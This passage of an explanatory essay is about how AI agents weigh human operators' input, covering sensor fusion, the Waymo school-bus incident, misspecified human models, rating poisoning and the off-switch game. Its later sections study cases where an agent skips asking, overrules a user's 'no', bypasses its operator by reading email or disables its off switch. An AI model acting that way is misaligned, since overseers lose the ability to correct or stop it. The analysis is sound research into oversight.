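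Operators could also watch the drone's own video, and in the formal model they know its current belief about the target, but the fusion rule treats their answers as independent of the drone's camera. An operator who looks at the drone's best guess before answering could simply repeat it, and the drone would count the answer as new evidence. The effect was probably small here, because the fixed cameras showed operators places the drone couldn't see.

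### Which rock did the astronaut mean?

HARPS has only one target, so it is clear what a statement refers to. With several targets, the agent may have to work out which one the operator means, and whether the operator has mistaken something else for it. *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing* (Wakayama and Ahmed, 2021) studies this with a simulated Mars rover. The rover has to find four specimens: a large calcite, a rounded calcite, a large pyroxene and a rounded pyroxene. An astronaut in orbit looks at pictures from the rover and a scout drone and sends remarks such as "Some good calcite is near ahead of you", without saying which calcite.

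The rover considers every explanation of the remark, including that it is simply wrong. It gives each explanation a weight:

- For "the remark is wrong", the weight is the astronaut's false-report rate divided by the number of possible remarks, since a false remark could equally well be any of them.
- For "the remark is about specimen i", it is the prior probability of that explanation, multiplied by how likely the remark is given where the rover currently believes specimen i to be.

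The rover then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Its new map for each specimen is a mixture of its old map and the map it would have if the remark were about that specimen.

Suppose the astronaut is wrong 20% of the time, there are eight possible remarks, and a correct remark about calcite is equally likely to mean either specimen. Given the rover's current maps, the chance of "near ahead" is 30% for the large calcite and 5% for the rounded one. The weights are 0.2 / 8 = 0.025 for a false remark, 0.8 / 2 × 0.3 = 0.12 for the large calcite and 0.8 / 2 × 0.05 = 0.02 for the rounded one. Rescaled to add up to 100%, they become 15%, 73% and 12%. If the rover had already searched the ground ahead and found nothing, the chance of "near ahead" might be 2% for both specimens, and the probability that the remark was false would rise to 61%.

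Wakayama and Ahmed compared this method with four alternatives, running 20 simulated missions for each. The simulated astronaut's false-report rate was 10% with the rover's pictures and 20% with the drone's.

| How the rover treats the astronaut's remarks | Missions that found all four specimens | Average specimens found |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them and uses its own detector | 0 of 20 | 2.4 |
| Believes all of them | 0 of 20 | 1.4 |
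| Gives each possible specimen a fixed, equal weight | 14 of 20 | 3.4 |
| Keeps only the most probable explanation | 5 of 20 | 2.15 |
| Weighs all the explanations | 19 of 20 | 3.95 |

The rover did worse when it believed everything the astronaut said than when it had no astronaut. A single false remark could remove nearly all the probability from a specimen's true location, and finding nothing at the wrong spot didn't restore it. Keeping only the most probable explanation of a remark had the same weakness, although the rover took shorter routes in the few missions that succeeded. Weighing all the explanations leaves some probability where it was, so the rover can recover when it reaches the wrong spot and finds no calcite.

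This method judges a remark by how well it fits what the rover already believes, so it is slow to accept a surprising truth. In one example, the rover trusted a false remark that matched its map more than a true one that didn't. The rover did badly when it assumed too low a false-report rate for the astronaut, and usually did well when the assumed rate was correct or too high. The results in HARPS also favoured mild pessimism about the operator, but neither paper's result comes from tests with real people.

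### A school bus in Austin

When a Waymo robotaxi on a public road is unsure about something, it can send a question to a remote human assistant. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes one such exchange in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so drivers in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, and nobody crashed.

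The car had stopped correctly and sent the right question, but the answer it received was wrong. Earlier incidents in Austin had a different cause. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars had stopped for school buses but set off again before the buses had switched off their signals, because the software had determined that the cars might be in the way. Waymo changed the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, about two months before the January incident.

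The NTSB has published only preliminary findings and has not given a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB has since added another Austin case, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

A second agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026 (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and will assess whether the software change was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the change (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA still has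 to establish what caused them, so the January exchange may not be typical. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

### Advice that the car can reject

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says the company's remote assistants don't drive the cars or watch them continuously, but respond to requests with advice "which the system can decide to use or reject". Waymo and six other companies told Senator Edward Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this.

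The incident shows that the car acted on a wrong answer, but not that it was unable to reject it. Whether a vehicle can safely reject advice also depends on the kind of advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Markey that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion "only if and when" they can find a safe way to do so. A vehicle can use its own sensors to check whether a suggested path is clear. It has no such check for the answer to "are the signals active?", because that is what it was unsure about, so it has to weigh the answer against its own evidence, as in the fusion rule.

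Waymo hasn't published the probabilities its car used, so these numbers are invented. Suppose the sensors give a 95% chance that the signals are active, and remote assistants answer this question correctly 98% of the time. If an assistant answers "No", the weight for active signals is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, and the weight for inactive ones is 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049. The chance that the signals are active is then 0.019 / 0.068, or about 28%.

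The car should pass only if the expected harm from passing is lower than the expected harm from waiting. With a 28% chance that passing is wrong, a wrongful pass would have to be less than about 2.6 times as bad as a needless wait. A needless wait wastes a minute or so, while a wrongful pass breaks the law and could kill a child, so the car should stay where it is, even though the assistant is probably right.

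If passing wrongly were a thousand times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car could pass only once the chance of active signals was below about 0.1%. If the car's initial estimate were 95%, a single "No" would be enough only if assistants were wrong less than once in about 19,000 answers. If the estimate were 5%, a "No" from a 98% accurate assistant would lower it to roughly 0.1%, about the threshold for passing. The Austin car may therefore have started with an estimate well below 95%, or it may have let the answer override its estimate.

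The 98% in these examples has to be the assistants' accuracy on the questions that cars actually send. Cars ask about the cases they find hard, such as a bus in glare or half hidden by a lorry, and people may find many of those hard too. If assistants are right only 80% of the time on these, a "No" lowers the chance that the signals are active from 95% to 83%.

A person's answer adds less information when it relies on the same evidence as the car's software. Waymo's *Fleet response* says that remote assistants can watch live video from the car's cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives. If the software has missed a stop arm, the 3D picture may leave it out too, and an assistant who relies on that picture will repeat the mistake. A second assistant would be watching the same video, so the two people's errors would not be independent. If they were, two "No" answers at 98% accuracy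 would reduce the chance from 95% to 0.8%. If the car waits a few more seconds, it gets a new view of the bus and may see a child climb aboard or the stop arms fold in.

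## How can an operator's behaviour mislead the agent?

The remote assistant in Austin gave a wrong answer by mistake, and a participant in the drone study gave a false one on purpose. An agent can't tell an honest mistake from a lie from the words alone. The simplest precaution is to assume the operator is less reliable, which under noisy rationality means lowering β. The table shows how well this works for six sources of error in the case of the robot arm that carries a mug past a laptop.

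| Source of the error | Example | Does a lower β help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | The operator bumps the arm while reaching for a pen | Yes, because slips tend to cancel out over many responses |
| Systematic bias | The operator thinks only about the next two seconds of the path | It only delays the wrong conclusion |
| False belief | The operator takes the closed laptop for a tray | It only delays the wrong conclusion |
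| Inattention | The operator is reading a message and does nothing | Partly, but a low β describes someone who pushes at random, not someone who never pushes |
| Deliberate deception | The operator says the laptop is waterproof, to avoid a slow detour | No, because any β above 0 still moves the belief towards the lie |
| Message from someone else | A visitor calls out "straight over is fine" | No, because the robot first has to work out who spoke |

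Suppose the operator wants the robot to be careful but mistakes the laptop for a tray, and so never pushes the arm away. With the values used earlier, one missing push lowers the robot's belief in "care" from 50% to 14% at β = 1. At β = 0.2, the belief falls only to 42% after one trip, but to 4% after ten. A lower β shrinks the effect of each response without changing which objective the response favours. At β = 0 the robot avoids the mistake, but it also learns nothing from operators who recognise the laptop.

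The robot needs a human model that includes the possibility that the operator hasn't recognised the laptop. The robot would then treat the ten missing pushes as the result of one mistake. Researchers call a human model, or a set of possible objectives, misspecified when it leaves out the truth.

### The short-sighted walker

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much less accurately a robot infers people's objectives when it has the wrong model of their behaviour. They used simulated people because real people have a mixture of biases, and nobody can look up their true objectives to check what the robot inferred.

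Their starting point is the Bellman equation, which describes how a perfect planner values a state:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

For each action, the planner adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows and averages over the possible outcomes. It then picks the action with the highest average. Each bias changes one part of this equation. An optimist overestimates the probability P of good outcomes, a loss-averse person exaggerates negative rewards, and a short-sighted person has a smaller discount factor γ or ignores rewards beyond the first few steps.

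In one test, a person crosses a 5 × 5 grid of ice with holes in it. Each step goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise, and the person loses 10 points for falling into a hole. The grid also has two rewards, and the robot has to work out what each is worth to the person.

Suppose the far reward is worth 4 and the near reward is worth either 1 or nothing. A rational person takes the long way round a hole to the far reward in both cases, so the robot can't infer the near reward's value from that choice. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes to the near reward only if it is worth 1, so a robot that accounts for the short planning horizon can tell which value the reward has.

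If the robot instead assumes noisy rationality, it infers that someone who settles for the near reward can't value the far one much more. But a person who looks at most four steps ahead hasn't considered the far reward. In a simplified version, the near reward is worth 1, the far one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4, and walking doesn't reduce the reward. At β = 1, a noisily rational person would choose the near reward 50% of the time if the far one were worth 1, and 5% of the time if it were worth 4. The choice therefore lowers the robot's belief that the far reward is worth 4 from 50% to 9%. The short-sighted person would have chosen the near reward in both cases, so the robot would have done better to ignore the choice and keep its belief at 50%.

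In both small random worlds and a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues found that wrongly assuming a person is noisily rational did far more harm than the biases themselves, and was sometimes worse than learning nothing. When the robot had the right model of the person, every bias they tried in the random worlds except loss aversion could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality, at least at some strengths. Random noise can also help, because the rate of mistakes shows how strong a preference is. A perfect chooser always takes an option worth 1 or 3 over one worth nothing, while a noisy chooser at β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 95% if it is worth 3.

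In the driving simulation, the robot had to learn which of four weights a driver put on speed while merging between two cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever weight they put on speed, so they gave the robot almost no information. Drivers who planned three steps ahead gave it about half the information it needed, because those who cared most about speed overtook by going off the road, which helped the robot identify their preference but is not behaviour it should copy.

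The robot can benefit from an imperfect model of the person's bias. When it knew the type of bias but not its strength, it did much better in many cases than when it assumed noisy rationality. It also did better when it modelled the wrong form of short-sightedness, such as a steep discount when the person had a fixed planning horizon.

### When small modelling errors become large ones

However, an approximate model is not always safe. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this for tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any set of demonstrations, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the robot's model, but who causes the robot to estimate θ with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

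In a version of their example, an operator sets a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and a higher θ means that the operator prefers higher settings. The robot sees the operator choose 1 and concludes that θ is high. But suppose that people with a low θ greatly overestimate the value of settings very close to 1. This range is so narrow that the error barely changes the overall probabilities, and the robot's model looks almost perfect. However, the only choice the robot saw falls within that range, so its conclusion about θ may be wrong.

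Such a person is contrived, and Hong and colleagues also give conditions under which errors stay proportionate:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the KL divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person meets. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of a choice peaks as θ varies. The limit applies to the squared error, so cutting D to a quarter halves the limit on the typical error.

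For this to hold, the data must pick out a single best θ, and the logarithm of each choice's probability must curve downwards as θ changes. Roughly, this means an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises can't become attractive again later. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't turn them towards vanilla. Hong and colleagues found an exception on a 3 × 3 grid, where going up was the best move for θ from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, but not in between. Someone who goes up could therefore have a θ in either range.

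They then tested the result on three 8 × 4 grids. A simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth 3, with a 30% chance that any move would go astray. Some simulated people underestimated that chance and others undervalued the future, while the robot assumed that they did neither. The robot's error in estimating the goal's value grew less than proportionally with the error in its model of the person. The researchers found a similar relationship in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. There, the robot had to infer the pad's location.

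In the last test, the researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the robot's model of the player from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the robot's estimate of the landing pad's position improved, and no small modelling error caused a large mistake. This result is encouraging, but the players came from the researchers' own lab and institute, and the program pooled their habits into one average player.

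*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of algorithms that learn from people's preferences and were published from 2012 to 2024. Researchers had tested fewer than half of these algorithms on people other than the authors.

The two studies are compatible. Noisy rationality is a very poor model of someone who looks four steps ahead, so even an error proportionate to the model's inaccuracy can be large.

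### What fitting β repairs

Many designers set β to 1 for every kind of response. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) instead measured β by telling people which objective to pursue, collecting their responses, and choosing the value that made those responses most likely. They did this separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, because a person who can tell which of two paths is better may be bad at steering a robot along either.

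In simulations with unreliable people, using the fitted β led to much better decisions than assuming β = 1, and worked about as well as using the true value. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone mistakenly picks an option worth 2 less than the best one. Under the true objective, the model gives that choice a probability of at most e^(−2β), which is 14% at β = 1 but only 0.005% at β = 5. A robot that assumes β = 5 may therefore nearly rule out the true objective after one mistake. If it assumes too low a β, it mainly learns more slowly.

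Ghosal and colleagues then gave the simulated people biases that no value of β can describe exactly. Fitting β partly made up for short-sightedness and for a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment, but not for optimism. The best β for an optimist varied widely from one objective to another, so a value measured on one task didn't carry over to the next.

Even a model that fits a person's behaviour well may not identify their objective. Noisy rationality could closely match the behaviour of extremely short-sighted people, but nearly every objective matched it equally well. A designer who checked only how well the model predicted behaviour would have missed this problem.

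In a study with seven people, fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations, which people gave using controls that the researchers had deliberately made slippery. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. But fitting β this way requires people to act on an objective that somebody else has given them, and they may behave differently when they pursue their own.

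Feedback types also differ in ways that β doesn't capture. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, give each type its own likelihood. In their model of an interruption, the operator's patience runs out as the robot's mistakes add up:

P(stop now, if not stopped earlier) = 1 − exp(−λ × accumulated shortfall)

The model can give recent mistakes more weight than old ones. A larger λ means the operator is more likely to stop the robot for the same shortfall. At λ = 0.1, the chance of a stop is about 10% when the shortfall is 1 and 39% when it is 5. A robot using this model can attribute a stop to something it did several steps earlier, not just to its latest move.

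Another option is to adjust β for each response. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models, which learn from people's comparisons to score a language model's answers. One of its examples is the Linda problem, in which people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most then say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

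If three-quarters of raters make this mistake, using the same lower β for all of them doesn't help, since the majority still favours the wrong answer. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model how likely it is that each choice reflects a bias, and set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − d)))

where d is the estimated chance of bias, t is a threshold and k controls how abruptly β changes around it. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, a choice with d = 10% gets a β of 0.98, and one with d = 90% gets 0.02. The estimate depends on the answer the rater chose as well as on the question, so a rater who avoids the Linda trap keeps full influence.

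Language models trained this way preferred unbiased answers more often, without getting worse at unrelated tasks, even though simulated raters favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The method relies on the judging model to recognise bias. For some types of bias, the judge systematically picked the wrong answer, so the researchers had to correct its verdicts using 20 labelled examples for each type.

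### Is it a want or a mistake?

An agent can't learn what counts as a bias from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward, R, which is what they want, and a planner, p, which turns wants into actions and contains all their biases. The agent sees only the result, p(R). If an operator always pushes the mug away from the laptop, the obvious explanation is that they want to protect it and know how. But other explanations fit just as well:

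- The operator wants nothing at all and pushes out of habit.
- The operator wants to make exactly these pushes, for their own sake.
- The operator wants coffee on the laptop and always does the opposite of what would achieve it.

More observation can't reveal which of these explanations is right, because they can agree on every action the operator would ever take. Preferring the simplest one doesn't help either, because negating both the reward and the planner turns the obvious explanation into the perverse one and adds almost no complexity.

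Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the empty ones because it has to specify every human bias. This is a conjecture, and it seems weaker to me than the minus-sign argument. Human behaviour is complex, and the sensible explanation might still be the shortest way to generate it.

People nonetheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, and hope that a few such assumptions will be enough for an agent to make these judgements too. For example, an agent could assume that people do better than chance at getting what they want. Noisy rationality includes this assumption by requiring β to be positive. The assumption rules out the operator who wants coffee on the laptop, but it doesn't determine whether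 someone who keeps eating biscuits wants the biscuits or lacks self-control.

An agent can learn more from a person's behaviour if it makes stronger assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that an agent can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by observing them in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. The agent still needs a model of how the person decides. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which rules out mistaken operators such as the one who sees a tray. However, the agent may not need to know the whole objective, because some predictions about what people would do in new circumstances hold even when their rewards remain uncertain.

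Many people discount the future hyperbolically, so they prefer the larger of two distant rewards but switch to the smaller one when it is close. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that even unlimited data on such people's behaviour doesn't give an agent enough information about their rewards to identify the best policy for them. The agent can at least consider several explanations of their behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together. When a few actions fit several explanations, the program can reproduce the range of explanations that human observers give.

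### People who forget

If the agent already knows the person's objective, it can infer their beliefs from their actions. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) does this for people whose memories fade. Its simulated person looks at an object in one room of a maze, then walks down a corridor and turns towards the matching object. At every step, each sighting has a fixed chance of disappearing from the person's memory, and the person acts sensibly on whatever they still remember.

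Forgetting can make a person's behaviour look irrational from outside. With perfect memory, the person looks once and goes straight to the goal. With a 40% chance of forgetting at each step, they linger to look several times. This is sensible because they have only a 22% chance of remembering one sighting for three steps, but a 52% chance of remembering at least one of three fresh sightings for that long. At 70%, they sometimes turn back to check again, and with no memory at all, they guess without going to the room to look.

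The agent considers many possible rates of forgetting and, for each, simulates what the person might still remember. It then gives more weight to the rates that best explain the person's latest move. On average, the error in its estimate fell by 90% within 45 steps. The researchers also trained an assistant to use these estimates. The assistant mostly didn't intervene when people had good memories. It reminded moderately forgetful people what they had seen, and told the most forgetful people which way to go, because they would have forgotten a reminder immediately.

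Zhu and colleagues tested only simulated people, and the agent knew the maze, the goal and how memories fade. So it never had to decide whether someone had turned back because they had forgotten the object or because they wanted something else in the room.

### Lies, poisoned ratings and strangers

A hostile rater can choose false answers that do the most damage, whereas honest people don't choose their mistakes. Suppose ten honest people compare two answers to an obscure medical question, and eight prefer the correct one. Seven false votes are enough to reverse the result, nine to eight. In a data set of 10,000 comparisons, those votes are only 0.07% of the total, so the average quality of the ratings would look fine. Lowering β for everyone would still leave the wrong answer ranked higher.

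Designers can limit the damage by capping each person's influence, collecting more ratings on sensitive topics, and mixing in questions with known answers. If they record who gave each rating, they can also remove a hostile rater's votes later and retrain the model. These measures can still fail, because a group can coordinate and a careful attacker can answer the test questions honestly. A rater who disagrees with everybody else may also be the only one who knows the subject.

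Filtering out bad raters also can't remove a bias that comes from elsewhere. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examines a bias that comes from the model being trained. It reports tests of three reward models designed to be robust, using pairs of answers with similar content, where one answer in each pair contained the word "AI". All three favoured the answers with the word, and one gave them the higher score in 96.8% of pairs. The trained model's answers containing "AI" had been better on average, so even an accurate preference for quality could reinforce the word.

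A message from someone other than the operator may contain no information about the operator's objective, but it can still be useful evidence about the world. If a visitor says that a shelf is loose, the robot should probably look at it, but a visitor who says "bring me the blue box" hasn't changed what the operator wants.

The agent often can't be sure who is speaking. Suppose a robot arm thinks the operator is equally likely to want speed or care, and then hears "straight over is fine". The operator would say this 60% of the time if they wanted speed and 10% if they wanted care. Anyone else would say it 30% of the time, whichever the operator wanted. The robot's belief that the operator wants speed should rise to 86% if the operator certainly spoke, but only to 69% if there is an even chance that somebody else did. If somebody else certainly spoke, the belief should stay at 50%.

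That calculation assumes that strangers speak without regard to what the robot will do next. An attacker chooses the words most likely to make the robot comply, and may be able to imitate the operator's voice. Before doing anything that could do serious damage or be hard to undo, the robot should therefore confirm the request through a channel the attacker is unlikely to control, such as a button on the arm itself.

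## When should the agent do what it is told?

A button on the robot's arm can establish who is speaking, but that person may still be wrong. Operators give orders in a hurry and overlook things the agent has noticed. An agent that obeys every order will carry out their mistakes, but letting it obey only the orders it agrees with would leave it under nobody's control.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to a single decision. An agent has a plan that is worth U to its operator. The operator knows U and the agent doesn't, but both want it to be as high as possible. This makes it a small assistance game, a model in which a person and an agent share one objective that only the person knows. The agent moves first and has three options:

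- Act without giving the operator a chance to object, which is worth U.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Defer, by announcing the plan and waiting. The operator then either allows the plan, which is worth U, or switches the agent off, which is worth 0.

Suppose a software agent plans to delete its operator's old files. It estimates a 60% chance that the operator will be glad of the space (a value of +10) and a 40% chance that some of the files still matter (a value of −12).

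| What the agent does | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | +10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to a perfect judge | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defers to a judge who is wrong 20% of the time | +8 | −2.4 | 3.84 |

If the operator is wrong at rate e, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 12 = 6 − 10.8e

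If e is below about 44%, this is more than the 1.2 from acting, so the agent should defer even to a rather poor judge.

The same 44% error rate is the point at which a "no" stops changing the agent's decision. If the operator is wrong 20% of the time, a "no" lowers the chance that the plan is good from 60% to 27%, and carrying it out then has an expected value of −6. If the operator is wrong half the time, a "no" leaves the chance at 60%, so the agent would still expect to gain by going ahead and has no reason to let the "no" bind it.

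Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational operator is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the agent thinks its plan could be good but could also be bad. This holds even if the agent is 99% sure the plan is good, although the gain is then small.

### What the argument needs

The agent gains from deferring only if it is uncertain about U. If it were sure that clearing the files was worth +10, deferring would be worth 10 × (1 − e), which is less than 10 if the operator ever makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also notes that an agent has less incentive to defer when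 it is too certain of what people want and knows they are irrational.

The operator's choice also has to carry information about U. Suppose the agent believes the operator will let the plan go ahead with a fixed probability p, whatever the plan is worth. Deferring is then worth 1.2p, which is never more than the 1.2 from acting, so the agent has a reason to disable its off switch.

Under noisy rationality, the operator allows the plan with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)), so mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out exactly when an agent should defer to such an operator. If the agent's belief about U is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it should defer when

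|μ| ≤ βσ² / 2

With β = 1 and σ = 1, the limit is 0.5, so an agent that expects its plan to be worth 0.4 defers, and one that expects 0.6 acts. Doubling σ raises the limit to 2, and halving β instead lowers it to 0.25. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers beliefs and human errors of any shape, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

An agent can be too uncertain about what its operator wants. If it ignores good evidence about this, it will often propose the wrong plan. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Adding uncertainty beyond that made it more willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell more when it had more plans to choose from.

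The model also assumes that the operator's decision is the agent's only source of information about U. Suppose the software agent could find out for certain whether the files matter by reading the operator's email. If it disabled the switch, read the email and then decided, it would expect 6, compared with 6 − 10.8e for deferring. It would therefore bypass any operator who ever made mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the assumption as a third condition for deference, alongside the agent's uncertainty and an accurate model of the human. I think this is a serious limitation because a capable agent will usually have plenty of other evidence about what people want.

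### Why an uncertain agent might not defer

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that even an agent that is uncertain about people's preferences may not defer, for two reasons.

First, the agent may not value learning. The case for deferring resembles Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. That theorem applies to agents that maximise expected value and are certain they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may turn down free information because the information could be misleading. An agent that works with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones may also turn it down. Designers could avoid building such agents, but Neth replies that many people are cautious in these ways and may want their agents to be cautious too.

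It is also hard to justify an agent's certainty that it will update correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so real agents approximate it at best, and a sophisticated agent would know that its updating could go wrong. Neth points out that any probability of such a failure, however small, creates some situation in which the agent should refuse free information. This is less of a concern in practice, because a tiny chance of failure justifies refusal only when the information is worth very little.

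Neth's second reason is that the agent may not be sure of learning the person's true preference. In one example, an assistant is thinking of booking an expensive hotel, and believes that the booking's value to its user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Deferring to a user who always answers correctly is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If a fraction ε of the user's answers are misleading, deferring is worth

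40.5 − 41ε

so the assistant should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The software agent in the earlier example tolerated an error rate of 44%, because it was much less sure of its plan.

The assistant may still want to hear the answer, since an agent can value information without deferring. If 2% of answers are misleading, deferring is worth 39.7, while hearing the answer and then choosing freely is worth 40. But an assistant free to choose would book the hotel whatever the user said. After a "no", it would still see a 16% chance that the user would like the hotel, and booking would be worth about 2.8 because the gain from a good stay is so much larger than the loss from a bad one.

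The assistant may be right to overrule the user, since it estimates that the "no" is fairly likely to be a mistake. Neth accepts this if the assistant's initial beliefs are reasonable. However, the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to write down people's preferences correctly. If deference depends on the agent's initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get the beliefs right instead, which may be just as difficult.

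Designers could also build an agent that ignores the possibility of misleading answers. Neth doubts that anyone would use one for important work, because it would understand people poorly. Neth also doesn't think the off-switch game can be defended by arguing that failures to defer will be very rare, because one failure could be irreversible and people mislead others about their preferences often enough to make failures more than a remote possibility.

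These objections refute the guarantee, but not the general tendency for uncertain agents to defer. However, that tendency is weakest in agents that are very confident, and people most need to stop an agent when it is confident and wrong.

Neth sets aside a further worry that nothing in today's AI designs obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value. *The Oversight Game* (2025) relies less on explicit beliefs. In this multi-step version, an agent learns from rewards when to act alone and when to ask, so its deference depends on those rewards and not on uncertainty about what people want.

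### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes that the operator knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that an agent may do best by not deferring, even if it shares its operator's objective and the operator is perfectly rational.

In their main example, an operator asks an agent to write code that deletes some files. The operator's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the operator knows which. The code turns out to be either legacy code or modern code, also with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. Running the code has these values:

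| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

If the agent always asks before running the code, an operator with version 1.0 refuses because the average payoff from running it would be −1, while an operator with version 2.0 agrees because the average would be +2. The overall average payoff is 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the overall average rises to 7/4. Operators with version 1.0 now benefit from legacy code, and the only downside is that legacy code fails harmlessly on version 2.0.

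Giving the operator more information can make the agent defer less. A variant of the example has three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If operators see only the first digit, the agent does best by always asking. If they see the full version number, the agent does best by running one type of code without asking, and the average value rises from 1 to 4/3. Operators can then infer from being asked that the agent has the other type, and they can make finer distinctions about it.

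Garber and colleagues show that letting the agent send a message can also reduce deference if the message is too short to include everything the agent has observed. If the agent can report all of its observations, there is an optimal policy in which it always defers. In the file example, the agent would only need to say "legacy" or "modern" when it asked. The operator could then make the right decision every time, and the average would rise to 2.

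In these examples, an agent that skips the question serves its operator well, as measured by the payoffs. Garber and colleagues are concerned because payoffs may leave out some of what people care about, including keeping control. They do not establish how often such cases arise in practice. Still, their results give designers a reason to make an agent explain what it knows when it asks for permission, rather than just ask a yes-or-no question.

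### Two agents with one overseer

An agent that defers when it works alone may stop deferring when it works alongside another. Agrawal and colleagues describe a firm with two advertising campaigns, each run by its own agent. One marketing manager, who knows what each campaign is worth but chooses with β = 1, can stop either. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, and the result is worth 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other −0.48, with σ = 1 for both.

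If the other campaign were cancelled, each agent would ask the manager first, because waiting is worth about 0.49 and launching 0.48. But when both agents are active, an agent that waits risks the manager allowing only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. The only stable outcome in which neither agent chooses at random is for both to launch without asking. By their own estimates, this is worth −0.10 to the first agent and 0.10 to the second, compared with 0.39 and 0.40 if both had waited.

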